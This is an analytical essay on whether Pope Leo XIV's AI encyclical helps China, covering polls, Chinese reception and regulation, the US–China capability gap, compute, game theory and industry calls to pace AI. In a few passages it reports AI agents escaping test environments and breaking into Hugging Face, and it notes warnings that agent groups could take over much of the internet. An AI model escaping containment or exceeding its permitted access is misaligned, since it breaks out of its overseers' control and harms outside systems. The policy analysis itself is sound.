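The label doesn't fit the rest of the letter well. Leo criticizes what Catholic writers call the "technocratic paradigm", the habit of treating every human problem as a technical one. Risse thinks Leo's most useful move is to connect this habit with the concentration of power in a few companies. Leo also says in paragraph 110 that regulation is not enough, which he would have no reason to say if his real subject were the merits of European regulation.

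The wish for rules may not be especially European, either. In the week before the launch, Trump was about to sign an executive order that could have given the American government more power over AI systems. He changed his mind at the last moment after Sacks and others objected. Mark Beall, a Catholic who runs the AI Policy Network in Washington, wants the religious right to have a say in AI policy and thinks the encyclical could help government leaders avoid some of the worst outcomes.

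"Anti-American" is the weakest part of Ball's complaint, because plenty of Americans dislike the power of their country's AI companies without disliking their country. The label has some basis, since many of the largest AI companies are American and an attack on their power falls mostly on American firms. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also says that the letter "exposes a vacuum in U.S. leadership". But one of the ten Americans at the launch wrote in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026) that the Church and much of the populist right agree on AI more than most people realize. The article argues that America should lead alongside the Holy See against technology driven by the Chinese Communist Party, which is nearly the reverse of what Thiel said at Aspen three weeks later.

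Papal letters on social questions have mixed politics and religion since *Rerum Novarum*, but Ball seems to assume that more of one means less of the other. Charles Camosy, a theologian at Fordham University, found the new encyclical "deeply, deeply theological" and was astonished that people outside the Church were taking it so seriously. A theological argument can lead to a political demand, and that demand may be bad, but Ball would have to show that it is bad rather than just call it political.

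Ball also predicted that the world would forget the encyclical in 24 hours, "or at least we will in America". If Americans had forgotten it that quickly, it could hardly have slowed their AI companies. Thiel was still attacking it four months later.

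## Whether only Americans would heed the pope

Thiel has made his argument in fragments, on a stage and in a podcast. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. The United States and China are racing to build and use the most capable AI.
2. Heeding the encyclical slows AI development.
3. Some Americans may heed it, and China's leaders will not.
4. Slowing only the United States helps the Chinese Communist Party.
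5. Whoever helps the party in effect works for it.

The conclusion is that Leo, by publishing the encyclical, is in effect working for the Chinese Communist Party.

For the argument to work, Leo has to bring about American limits on AI that would not have come anyway, and China has to carry on without limits of its own. Premise 3 therefore needs testing, even though a pope from Chicago surely has more influence in Washington than in Beijing. In *Pope Leo XIV, Peter Thiel, and the Future of Humanity*, Bär, a theologian at the University of Graz, summarizes Thiel as believing that authoritarian states develop AI "without restraint" while democracies hold themselves back by worrying about ethics. That belief could be false even if nobody in the Chinese government reads the encyclical, because China's leaders may want to limit AI for their own reasons.

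In the CNN text that Lawyers, Guns & Money quoted, Thiel objected to the pope's push for stronger international oversight of AI. Such oversight would presumably cover China too, so his claim depends even more on the assumption that only Americans would heed the pope. He must think that Beijing would refuse the oversight or cheat.

### Leo's standing with Americans

Catholics make up about a fifth of American adults, or roughly 50 million people. In a Pew Research Center survey that began the day after the encyclical came out, 78% of them had a favourable view of Pope Leo, as did 85% of those who go to Mass every week (Smith 2026, *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably*).

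Leo's support is weaker among the Catholics who matter most to Thiel's argument. A Republican administration runs American AI policy, and Leo has become less popular with Catholics who are Republicans or lean Republican. In August 2025, 84% of them viewed him favourably and 6% unfavourably. By June 2026 those figures were 72% and 22%, and 39% thought he had been too critical of the Trump administration. Smith notes that the June survey followed a public quarrel between Trump and Leo, largely over the war with Iran, in which Trump called Leo "terrible for Foreign Policy". So a dispute that had little to do with AI probably reduced Leo's support among some of the people best placed to act on his views about it.

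The wider public is friendly to Leo but less attentive. Verasight's *How Americans view Pope Leo XIV's role in politics* (2026) found that 48% of all adults viewed him favourably and 15% unfavourably, leaving more than a third with no clear opinion. Three-quarters said that if Leo votes, he should keep his choice private. Guskin and Schreier's *Americans have favorable view of Pope Leo* (2026) reported similarly warm feelings nearly three weeks before the encyclical appeared, so the encyclical can't be the source of his popularity.

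An Economist/YouGov survey from the week after the launch, reported by Scanlon in *Poll*, did ask about AI. Leo's favourable ratings exceeded his unfavourable ones by 37 points, the best result of any public figure on the list, and 61% agreed with him that AI can do good as long as it respects human dignity. Thiel could probably agree with that too, so it would have been more useful to ask whether the pope had changed anyone's mind about a law.

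Popular popes have also written letters that American governments ignored. Francis published *Laudato si'*, his encyclical on the environment, in June 2015, when Pew found that 86% of American Catholics viewed him favourably. The encyclical may have changed many Catholics' views on the climate, but the United States has since left the Paris climate agreement twice.

### Who has taken the letter up

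Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose California district includes much of Silicon Valley, is the clearest case of an American politician acting on *Magnifica Humanitas*. In August 2026 he helped lead a bipartisan delegation to the Vatican and spoke with Leo about the encyclical. He then wrote to the chief executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI to ask how they planned to align their technology with it. He also wants to know how they will prevent mass unemployment, according to his office's *Khanna Co-leads Delegation to Vatican, Discusses Ethical Framework for AI* (2026).

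An American lawmaker read the pope's letter and pressed eight companies, all of them American. Nobody in Beijing sent a similar letter to Alibaba or Huawei. Thiel could fairly use this as evidence that only Americans would heed the pope.

But Khanna is also the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the threat from the Chinese Communist Party. Competition with China was one of the subjects of the trip, and the delegation raised religious freedom in China at the Vatican. Khanna evidently sees no conflict between opposing the party and following the pope on AI. He may be wrong, but given his committee work, he is very unlikely to have overlooked the question.

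It's also unclear how much Leo changed Khanna's views. In February, three months before the encyclical, Khanna gave a talk at Stanford called "Who Controls the Future of AI: The Oligarchs or the People?", as a photograph in National Catholic Reporter shows. The pope seems to have given him a new authority to cite for a position he already held. Khanna's letters have no legal force, so a company can reply politely without changing what it does.

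Other signs of influence are vaguer. The National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* relies mainly on Anthony Granado, who meets politicians on behalf of the American bishops. Granado said "a lot of people are listening" and hoped this would lead to action, but he has a professional reason to be encouraging. The article's best evidence comes from Minnesota, where legislative staff asked a Catholic chaplain to lead a study group on the encyclical. This shows that people in government are reading it, though a study group is still far from legislation.

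Elham Tabassi, who directs the AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was more doubtful. Soon after the encyclical's launch, she said she did not expect it to drive "any sort of legislation", although it might influence the conversation. National Catholic Reporter contrasted her view with the attention the encyclical was still getting three months later, including an essay in which Bill Gates said it had fascinated him. But that attention does not contradict Tabassi's prediction, which was about laws.

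Vance, the Catholic vice president, also praised the encyclical. His praise matters more than Gates's interest because he is the official Thiel had most reason to worry about. Yet by November the administration had hardly changed its position on global rules. If Vance's praise didn't lead to a policy, another American reader's probably wouldn't either.

The industry's response was mixed. Taylor Black, a Microsoft executive who also directs an AI institute at the Catholic University of America, expected the letter to make people building AI ask what it means to be human, according to Fortune (2026). Engineers could consider that question at length without delaying their next model. KQED (2026), a San Francisco public broadcaster, described Silicon Valley's leaders as broadly sceptical of the pope's guidance.

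People in other countries also read the letter. Claudia Sheinbaum, the president of Mexico, read two paragraphs aloud at a press conference, and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, planned to take it on his summer holiday. This supports Thiel's argument a little, because he also worried about America's allies. But Germany already applies the European Union's AI Act, which was passed before Leo became pope.

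### The demand that was already there

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI before the pope called for it, or at least did not need him to persuade them. The National Catholic Register cites a 2026 University of Pennsylvania study in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The same share told YouGov that the technology was advancing too quickly. YouGov ran its survey within a week after the encyclical, so Leo could have affected the result slightly, but his letter is unlikely to have produced so large a majority that quickly.

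Congress also had bills pending. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Reason (2025) reported that it would require developers of advanced AI to submit information about their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval. The next day Hawley and another Democrat, Dick Durbin, introduced a bill that would let people sue AI companies over harmful products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, compares this to suing a maker of defective toys.

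The testing bill could slow a leading AI company because it would give a government department a say over the company's models, but it predates the encyclical by eight months. Most of the measures that Catholic advocates have connected with the letter would affect the AI race much less. The Kids Online Safety Act requires platforms to add protections for minors, and a bill from Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner would require employers to report jobs lost to AI. Both deal with the use and effects of AI rather than how fast companies develop it.

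Even these modest bills have not moved quickly. The children's bill has 76 sponsors from both parties and has been stuck in the Senate since 2025. A Minnesota bill to keep minors from using chatbots for recreation failed even though the state's bishops supported it.

Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to certain models that might threaten security, and Granado called it a possible turning point. The pope may have made the order slightly easier to sign. But Trump had nearly signed an AI order the week before the encyclical appeared, so the White House was already considering one. Later in the year, the heads of several leading AI companies also called for a slower pace, for their own reasons.

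The encyclical could still influence a few American lawmakers. The CSIS article argues that the Church connected AI to questions about what it means to be human, which American politicians had failed to do. A Republican senator who dislikes regulation but fears for children may find it easier to support a bill if the pope is calling for regulation than if only Democrats are, and that could decide a close vote. Thiel claimed only "a chance" that Americans would listen, and he is right about that.

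Leo has made this sort of influence harder by staying out of the details. In 2026 a central question in Congress was whether a federal AI law should override state laws. The Jesuit magazine America pointed out that the pope takes no side on this, though he does say things like "protect children". It quoted a priest, Father Kellerman, who approved and thought the Church should avoid technical prescriptions without being so vague that lawmakers have nothing to use. But legislators on either side can quote the letter, which makes it a weak tool for passing a particular bill.

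### The Catholic Church in China

Thiel's view of Beijing is better supported. The Chinese government counts about 6 million Catholics, and outside estimates go up to around 12 million, but even the highest figure is less than 1% of the population. The Communist Party forbids its members to practise a religion. China has no senior official like Vance, who might feel some duty to take a pope's teaching seriously.

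The government also allows Catholics to worship only in official churches under the state-run Chinese Catholic Patriotic Association, according to Human Rights Watch's *China*. Catholics in "underground" communities, which refuse to pledge allegiance to the party, face the heaviest pressure.

Rome and Beijing have had no formal diplomatic relations since 1951, and the Vatican still recognizes Taiwan. Their main channel is an unpublished 2018 agreement on appointing bishops, which they renewed in October 2024 for four years. Hungarian Conservative's *The Precarious Situation of China's Underground Catholics*, a hostile account, describes it as letting the Communist Party choose bishops whom the pope then confirms. The Vatican says the pope has the last word.

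The pope's final say over the appointment of bishops in China seems weaker in practice than it sounds. In April 2023 the Chinese authorities installed a new bishop in Shanghai without the pope's consent, and Francis accepted the appointment three months later. If a pope can't reliably decide who becomes bishop of Shanghai, he is unlikely to have much influence over how a company there trains its AI models.

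Cardinal Luis Antonio Tagle, a senior Vatican official, said in 2023 that Chinese Catholics follow guidance from Rome with "love, affection, and immediacy", according to Our Sunday Visitor's *Catholics in China Welcome, Follow Papal Teachings, Cardinal Says* (2023). Even if he was being optimistic, some ordinary Catholics in China would surely take *Magnifica Humanitas* to heart if they read it, and a Catholic engineer in Hangzhou might even raise it at work.

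Reading the letter may be difficult, though. The Vatican published it in Arabic, English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, but a library listing includes no Chinese edition. Bitter Winter, a magazine that campaigns for religious liberty in China, checked the official Catholic body's websites and found several articles praising a new law on ethnic unity but no reference to the encyclical. The Pillar's *Catholic clergy 'promote China's ethnic unity law'* repeats this finding, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

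The official Church may have been cautious because of what happened to an earlier papal letter. When Benedict XVI wrote to China's Catholics in 2007, the authorities made several Catholic websites remove the full text within hours, according to Catholic News Agency's *Papal Letter to Church in China is yanked from Chinese websites*. That letter was more sensitive than an encyclical about AI because it dealt directly with the Church in China, but anyone running a registered Catholic website would remember it.

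The government is also using AI to make such control easier. AsiaNews (2026) reported in June that China's religious affairs authority had promoted generative AI as a way to govern religion more efficiently. Older filters blocked sensitive words, but the new models can recognize content that departs from the party's view of religion however it is phrased. If a Chinese Catholic posts a summary of Leo's warnings about this kind of surveillance, such a system may therefore remove it.

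### Chinese readers of the encyclical

Some people in China did read the letter closely, and they were allowed to praise it. ShanghaiTech University's strategy note *罗马的 AI 审视* (2026; roughly "Rome's scrutiny of AI") came out the month of the launch. It calls the encyclical the most profound and systematic examination of AI by a supreme religious authority, and emphasizes Leo's attack on a "culture of power" run by a few technology oligarchs and his call to disarm AI.

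Researchers at a centre for global AI governance at Fudan University's *Pope Leo XIV's First AI Encyclical* (2026)|Fudan University

 published a longer reading in June. It is largely favourable, and the authors approve of Leo's view that a few countries and companies hold too much of the world's data and computing power. They also suggest that the Vatican has its own motives. In their account, the Church is losing young people in Europe and North America, climate change no longer builds consensus as well as it did, and AI offers Rome a new way to stay influential.

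Both groups chose the parts of the encyclical that suit China. Attacks on Silicon Valley's oligarchs and complaints that rich countries dominate AI cause no trouble in Shanghai. The Fudan researchers mention the danger of algorithms in public administration, but they never apply the warning to their own government. They end by praising open, inclusive and shared governance, in terms that Chinese diplomats also use.

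Leo does not name China, which leaves him open to this reading. Decode39's *Is China the elephant in the room of Pope's AI doctrine?* argues that his standards nonetheless count against China more heavily than against the West. He wants independent oversight and a right to contest automated decisions. Western countries at least have courts and newspapers through which people can demand these things, while China's political system does not allow oversight independent of the party. If that is right, China's leaders have an obvious reason not to follow the encyclical, because they would have to accept oversight the party does not control.

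Introvigne, an Italian sociologist of religion, compares the encyclical with an essay on AI in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the party's main training school. The essay appeared on 25 May, the same day as the encyclical, so it can't have been a reply. Its author, the party secretary of a leading Beijing university, treats AI as a way to build a Chinese system of knowledge under Marxist guidance and does not discuss surveillance, an omission Introvigne thinks was deliberate. The essay suggests that the party and the pope worry about different things, though one newspaper essay can't establish what Chinese leaders think.

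*Pope Leo XIV, artificial intelligence, and China's moral governance challenge* (Mong, 2026), published in a Hong Kong Catholic newspaper, connects Leo's ideas about human dignity with *ren*, the Confucian virtue of humaneness. This connection could help a Chinese reader accept the pope's argument without accepting the pope. But it is unlikely to change what the party leadership decides, and Thiel is almost certainly right that the leadership will not listen to Leo.

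### China's own limits on AI

China nevertheless regulates AI. Since August 2023, its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have applied to companies that offer such services to the Chinese public. Providers must keep their output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, further rules have required labels on AI-generated text, images and other material. The United States had no comparable federal system when Leo published his letter, so Chinese companies were already more restricted in this respect.

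Thiel could fairly reply that these are mostly rules about what a chatbot may say. The 2023 measures exempt organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train a very powerful model before most of the rules apply. The rules also do little to limit military use. Registering a product takes some time and money, but it restrains a company much less than a limit on how capable its model can be.

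China may be moving towards broader rules. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The whole life cycle presumably includes development as well as release, so the standards would close part of the gap in the existing measures. How much they would slow AI development depends on how strict they are, and the agency, which also wants economic growth, may prefer lenient ones.

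That month *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, went further and warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

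The essay is more interesting than a diplomatic speech because party officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership thinks, so its editors have less reason to print a warning merely to impress foreigners. The party also has a selfish reason to fear AI that nobody can control, because it works hard to keep control of everything else. That reason does not depend on what the pope writes, and it would probably restrain the party more dependably than an encyclical. Still, the essay is not a policy, and American executives have issued similar warnings for years while building larger models.

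### Whether Beijing means it

Chinese diplomats say some things that sound much like Leo. On 5 June, eleven days after the encyclical came out, a spokeswoman said that AI "should not be owned by major countries", much less dominated by rivalry between them, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026). She was answering a question from Chinese state television about competition with the United States, and the question did not mention the pope. China had been calling for international governance of AI since at least 2023, so the resemblance doesn't show that Leo persuaded anyone.

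Xi himself called for global governance of AI on 17 July, in a speech opening an AI conference in Shanghai. Catholic Outlook noted that a group of Nobel laureates in Rome had signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, inspired by the encyclical, the day before. The two events were planned separately, but together they make Thiel's account look incomplete, because the leader who supposedly benefits from the pope's call for global rules was making a similar call. Thiel had time to address this before he repeated his argument in Berlin two months later.

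He could have said, with decent grounds, that Xi was insincere. A country that is behind in a race gains if the front-runner agrees to slow down. International negotiations would also give China more influence over American companies, and they appeal to poorer countries whose support it wants. Decode39 points out that China has meanwhile been showing off autonomous military machines and exporting surveillance systems. Xi can speak in favour of governance without conceding anything, whereas letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be a major concession.

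But a self-interested government isn't necessarily insincere. Governments usually sign arms agreements because they expect to benefit, and the agreements can work if each side can check on the other. If China wants limits partly because it is behind, it might accept conditional restraint, or it might use the talks to gain time. Xi's general support for global governance doesn't show which it would do. The way to find out would be to propose terms specific enough that Beijing would have to accept or reject them.

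Catholic observers are split over Beijing's sincerity and, according to Catholic Outlook, over how well the Vatican is handling AI and Xi's China generally. Introvigne is among those who distrust Beijing, because he thinks surveillance is indispensable to the party and incompatible with what Leo wants. The dispute probably overlaps with the older one over the 2018 agreement on bishops. Catholics who think Rome gave away too much in that agreement have little reason to trust Beijing on AI, while those who defend it can argue that slow, imperfect talks are better than none.

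The Vatican's judgement of the Chinese government's sincerity deserves some caution, because the Vatican depends on that government's goodwill to appoint bishops and protect Catholics in China.

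## Whether slower American development would help China

Even if Beijing ignores the pope, China gains from his letter only if Americans who follow it build AI more slowly and the delay is long enough to matter. A country with a five-year lead could be quite cautious without losing it, but one only a few weeks ahead might fall behind while waiting for a single approval.

### How far ahead the United States is

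American companies have the strongest models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, released a new version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, which combines scores for coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second with 57. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46, the best result for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Although this compares closed models with an open one, it is a fair guide to the gap between the countries, because the leading closed models are American and the leading open ones are Chinese.

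On the previous version of the index, open and closed models were only 3 points apart. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a results page for that older version, puts the same model in fourth place with a score of 55. The results differ because the questions changed. About 60% of the new index uses private questions or withheld answers, so developers can't train their models on them. Chinese developers may have prepared more thoroughly for the public tests, or the new tasks may be harder. The 12-point gap is probably the better guide, because nobody could prepare for most of the new test.

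Some widely quoted percentages may therefore make China look closer to the United States than it is. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had shrunk to 6% in June, from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious motive to report a small gap, but Bloomberg's analysts have no such motive and found a similar trend.

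The gap between Chinese and American models is easier to interpret in months than in points. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an earlier closed American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, put the best open model six to seven months behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In July, British and American government testers gave the previous Kimi model an overall score of 32.2% for hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One of their tests measured how often a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber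 Capabilities* (2026).

The American lead in publicly released models is therefore about three to seven months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) also puts the American lead in research at a few months. The true lead may be longer, because companies don't release everything they build. In September, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of one model over safety concerns.

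David Gibson, who directs a centre on religion and culture at Fordham University, wrongly told National Catholic Reporter in July that China was already beating the United States at building what he called "anything-goes-AI". Chinese models were behind American ones in overall performance then and still are. The best evidence for his view was GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which had recently topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model completes programming tasks by itself. Gibson may have meant that China was ahead in building AI without rules, but China already regulated its chatbots more closely than the United States did.

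Thiel is right that the two countries are competing, but a lead in models is only part of the competition. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in a model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and engineering talent "fade into the background" when people discuss the race. A few months' lead in a chatbot would make little difference to a navy that needs years to put new software on its ships. Such a lead would matter more if AI began to improve itself quickly, because it could then grow into a large one.

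### Which rules would slow development

Politicians who took the encyclical seriously could pass a wide range of laws, many of which would slow American companies less than Thiel implies. A liability law, for instance, would let people sue a company whose model had harmed them. This would make a careless release more expensive, and a company might respond by testing for longer or leaving out a risky feature, while its engineers could keep training the next model. Very large damages could still scare off investors, so the effect on development depends a lot on how much companies would have to pay.

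Testing slows a company down when it has to wait for the result. Evaluators who work inside the company while it trains a model may hardly delay it. A law requiring government approval, like the one Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed, is a bigger threat to the American lead. An understaffed department could easily take several months to make a decision, which is about as long as the lead itself.

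A ban on weapons that choose their own targets might help China even though it would not delay general-purpose models. If the Chinese army built such weapons and the American army did not, the ban might help China more directly than slower American research would. Leo devotes much of his last chapter to AI weapons, so Thiel could have based a version of his argument on that chapter without claiming that the pope would slow the industry down.

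A pause in training would slow development. Leo doesn't call for one, although he does want governments to be able to slow AI down. Strict limits on new data centres could have much the same effect as a pause, because companies need more computers to train stronger models. His complaint about the environmental damage from data centres could lead a legislator to support such limits.

There is decent evidence that regulation can hurt a technology industry. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied Google's app store after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. But OpenAI is in a very different position from a three-person company that makes a weather app, because it can hire as many lawyers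 as it needs.

Chinese AI companies narrowed the gap with their American competitors, at least on public tests, while following chatbot rules that the American companies did not have. They might have narrowed it faster without those rules.

Parrack goes further and suggests that some restraint might not slow development. Over the summer OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have delayed the company by weeks or months. If it had gone more slowly and avoided these accidents, it might be just as far along now. That is plausible, but Parrack has to assume that a slower pace would have prevented the accidents, which is hard to prove.

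### Chips, electricity and cheap Chinese models

Access to chips probably affects the race more than any of the modest AI bills before Congress. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. On either estimate, the American advantage in hardware is much larger than the advantage in models.

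More computing power speeds up research, but not in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast. If the estimate is right, an American laboratory could slow down considerably and still keep pace with a Chinese one.

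The hardware also matters for running AI once it is built. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9. If China spends half a unit on research and one American laboratory matches it, China has 0.5 units left to run its models and the United States has 8.5, which is the 17-to-1 advantage Parrack calculates. If three American laboratories each matched China, the advantage would still be 15 to 1. Even if China caught up in research, the United States could still have far more AI at work in its offices and armed forces.

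Parrack discusses several of the argument's weak points. China might pool its computers in one national project while American companies kept theirs separate. Chinese spies might steal an American model, which could erase the lead overnight however fast American research had been. American restrictions on chip sales might also fail. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers have moved about $3 billion in chips to China through Malaysia.

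Even leaky American restrictions on advanced computing seem to be having an effect. EconoTimes reported in late November that they could push Zhipu's next model from November into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or longer. A strict approval law might delay American companies by a comparable amount. Anthropic, which competes with these Chinese companies and wants the restrictions kept, attributes the democracies' lead in computing power partly to the restrictions.

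Electricity is more likely to give China an advantage, since it generates more than twice as much as the United States and has been adding capacity faster. China currently has too few advanced chips to make full use of that power. If it got enough, power shortages or local opposition to data centres could hold American companies back more than safety tests would.

American businesses also strengthen Chinese AI companies by choosing their products. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, easy to customize and worked well. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Heavy regulation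 could push more businesses toward Chinese models by raising the price of American ones or discouraging American companies from releasing open models. Chinese companies could then gain customers even if the best American model stayed well ahead. But Airbnb, DoorDash and the others turned to Chinese models while the United States had very few federal rules on AI, so regulation can't be the main reason.

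### What happens if only one country slows down

A simple example can show which part of Thiel's argument works and which needs more support. In it, each country either races or restrains itself. The numbers in the table are invented. The first in each pair is the result for the United States, the second is the result for China, and higher is better.

| What the countries do | First game | Second game |
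|---|---|---|
| Both race | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Only the United States restrains itself | (1, 4) | (1, 3) |
| Only China restrains itself | (4, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Both restrain themselves | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

If both countries are racing and the United States slows down alone, its result falls from 2 to 1 in either game. China's result rises from 2 to 4 in the first game and from 2 to 3 in the second. Slowing down alone therefore helps China and hurts the United States in both games, as Thiel says.

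The games differ once both countries have agreed to hold back. In the first game, a prisoner's dilemma, each country gets 3 if both keep the agreement, but it could get 4 by secretly racing while the other holds back. If it expects the other to race, it also does better by racing, getting 2 instead of 1. Both therefore have a reason to break the agreement, even though each gets only 2 if both break it.

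In the second game, a country that breaks the agreement gets 3 instead of 4, so neither has a reason to break it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. But a country that expects its rival to race will race too, to get 2 rather than 1, and both could keep racing even though they would prefer to stop. They need to convince each other that they will hold back, but they don't need the threat of punishment to keep the agreement.

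The first game needs checking and enforcement. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating country with probability *q* and, if they do, the other country responds by racing too. The cheat gets 2 if caught and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 2*q*. It would get 3 by keeping its word, so with these numbers an agreement would hold only if inspectors caught more than half of all cheating. A heavier penalty would allow weaker inspection.

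A shared risk of catastrophe can make the first game work like the second. Suppose that if either country races, it could produce an AI that nobody can control, and that the expected damage to each country is *c*. In the first game, a country that races while the other holds back now gets 4 − *c*. If *c* is greater than 1, this is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so it no longer gains by cheating. A Chinese leader who shared the *Qiushi* essay's fears about uncontrollable AI might see the choice this way, even if the pope's views did not matter to them.

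This doesn't by itself justify one-sided restraint. If China races anyway, the danger remains and the United States has also given up its lead. Stopping alone helps the United States only if two countries racing are much more dangerous than one. If American racing adds a further expected loss of *d* to both countries, stopping alone moves the United States from 2 − *c* − *d* to 1 − *c*, which is an improvement when *d* is greater than 1. That could be true, because the most advanced models are American and would probably be the first to get out of control.

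But Chinese models can already do damage. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human input. An American slowdown would not remove that danger. Much of the disagreement between Thiel and people who want to slow AI down comes from different guesses about *c* and *d*, and nobody has a reliable way to measure either.

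The example also assumes that China would keep up its speed if the United States slowed down, but it may not. Chinese developers learn partly by training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. *America First*, an article in an online newsletter, argues that if Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, slower American releases could slow China too, even without a treaty. The article calls this speculation and calls for measuring how much of each Chinese release comes from American models. It also acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have invented several techniques that American ones now use, so their progress would be unlikely to stop. Still, if China had less to copy, it would gain less from one-sided American restraint than the table suggests.

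### The case for slowing down together

The main reply to Thiel is conditional restraint, in which neither country slows down unless the other does. People inside the AI companies began to argue publicly for something like this within a month of Thiel's appearance at Aspen. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for it. The letter came out on 28 July (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the number of signatures later rose to 1,171. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Christopher Olah, who had helped Leo present the encyclical in May.

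*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI that does much of the work of building better AI. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. It said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. This is essentially Thiel's point about one-sided restraint, but the signers treated it as a reason to build the tools for a joint slowdown.

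Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could attack targets nobody had told it to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought even an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the danger.

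He proposed three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with almost the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

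Only the final step of Amodei's plan is the kind of conditional restraint that answers Thiel. The middle step is one-sided, because democracies would agree among themselves to slow down while China remained free to race. Amodei thinks the democracies can safely do this because they are ahead. He also wants Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would help keep them ahead. His plan therefore depends on whether estimates like Parrack's are right.

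Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the September call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, noted that Thiel's position increasingly separates him from the people building the technology. He disagrees with the heads of two companies he has invested in, Anthropic and OpenAI. The executives who backed the call have at least as much reason as Thiel to worry about losing to a Chinese competitor, though their support doesn't prove that slowing down is wise.

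*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law based on the same ideas. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

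Under the speed limit, one wait of 60 to 90 days would use up two or three months of an American lead that is probably three to seven months. But each much stronger model might require another wait. Three waits would total six to nine months, which could eliminate the lead if China kept its present speed and the American advantage in computing power made up none of the difference. The company could presumably continue other research during each wait, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

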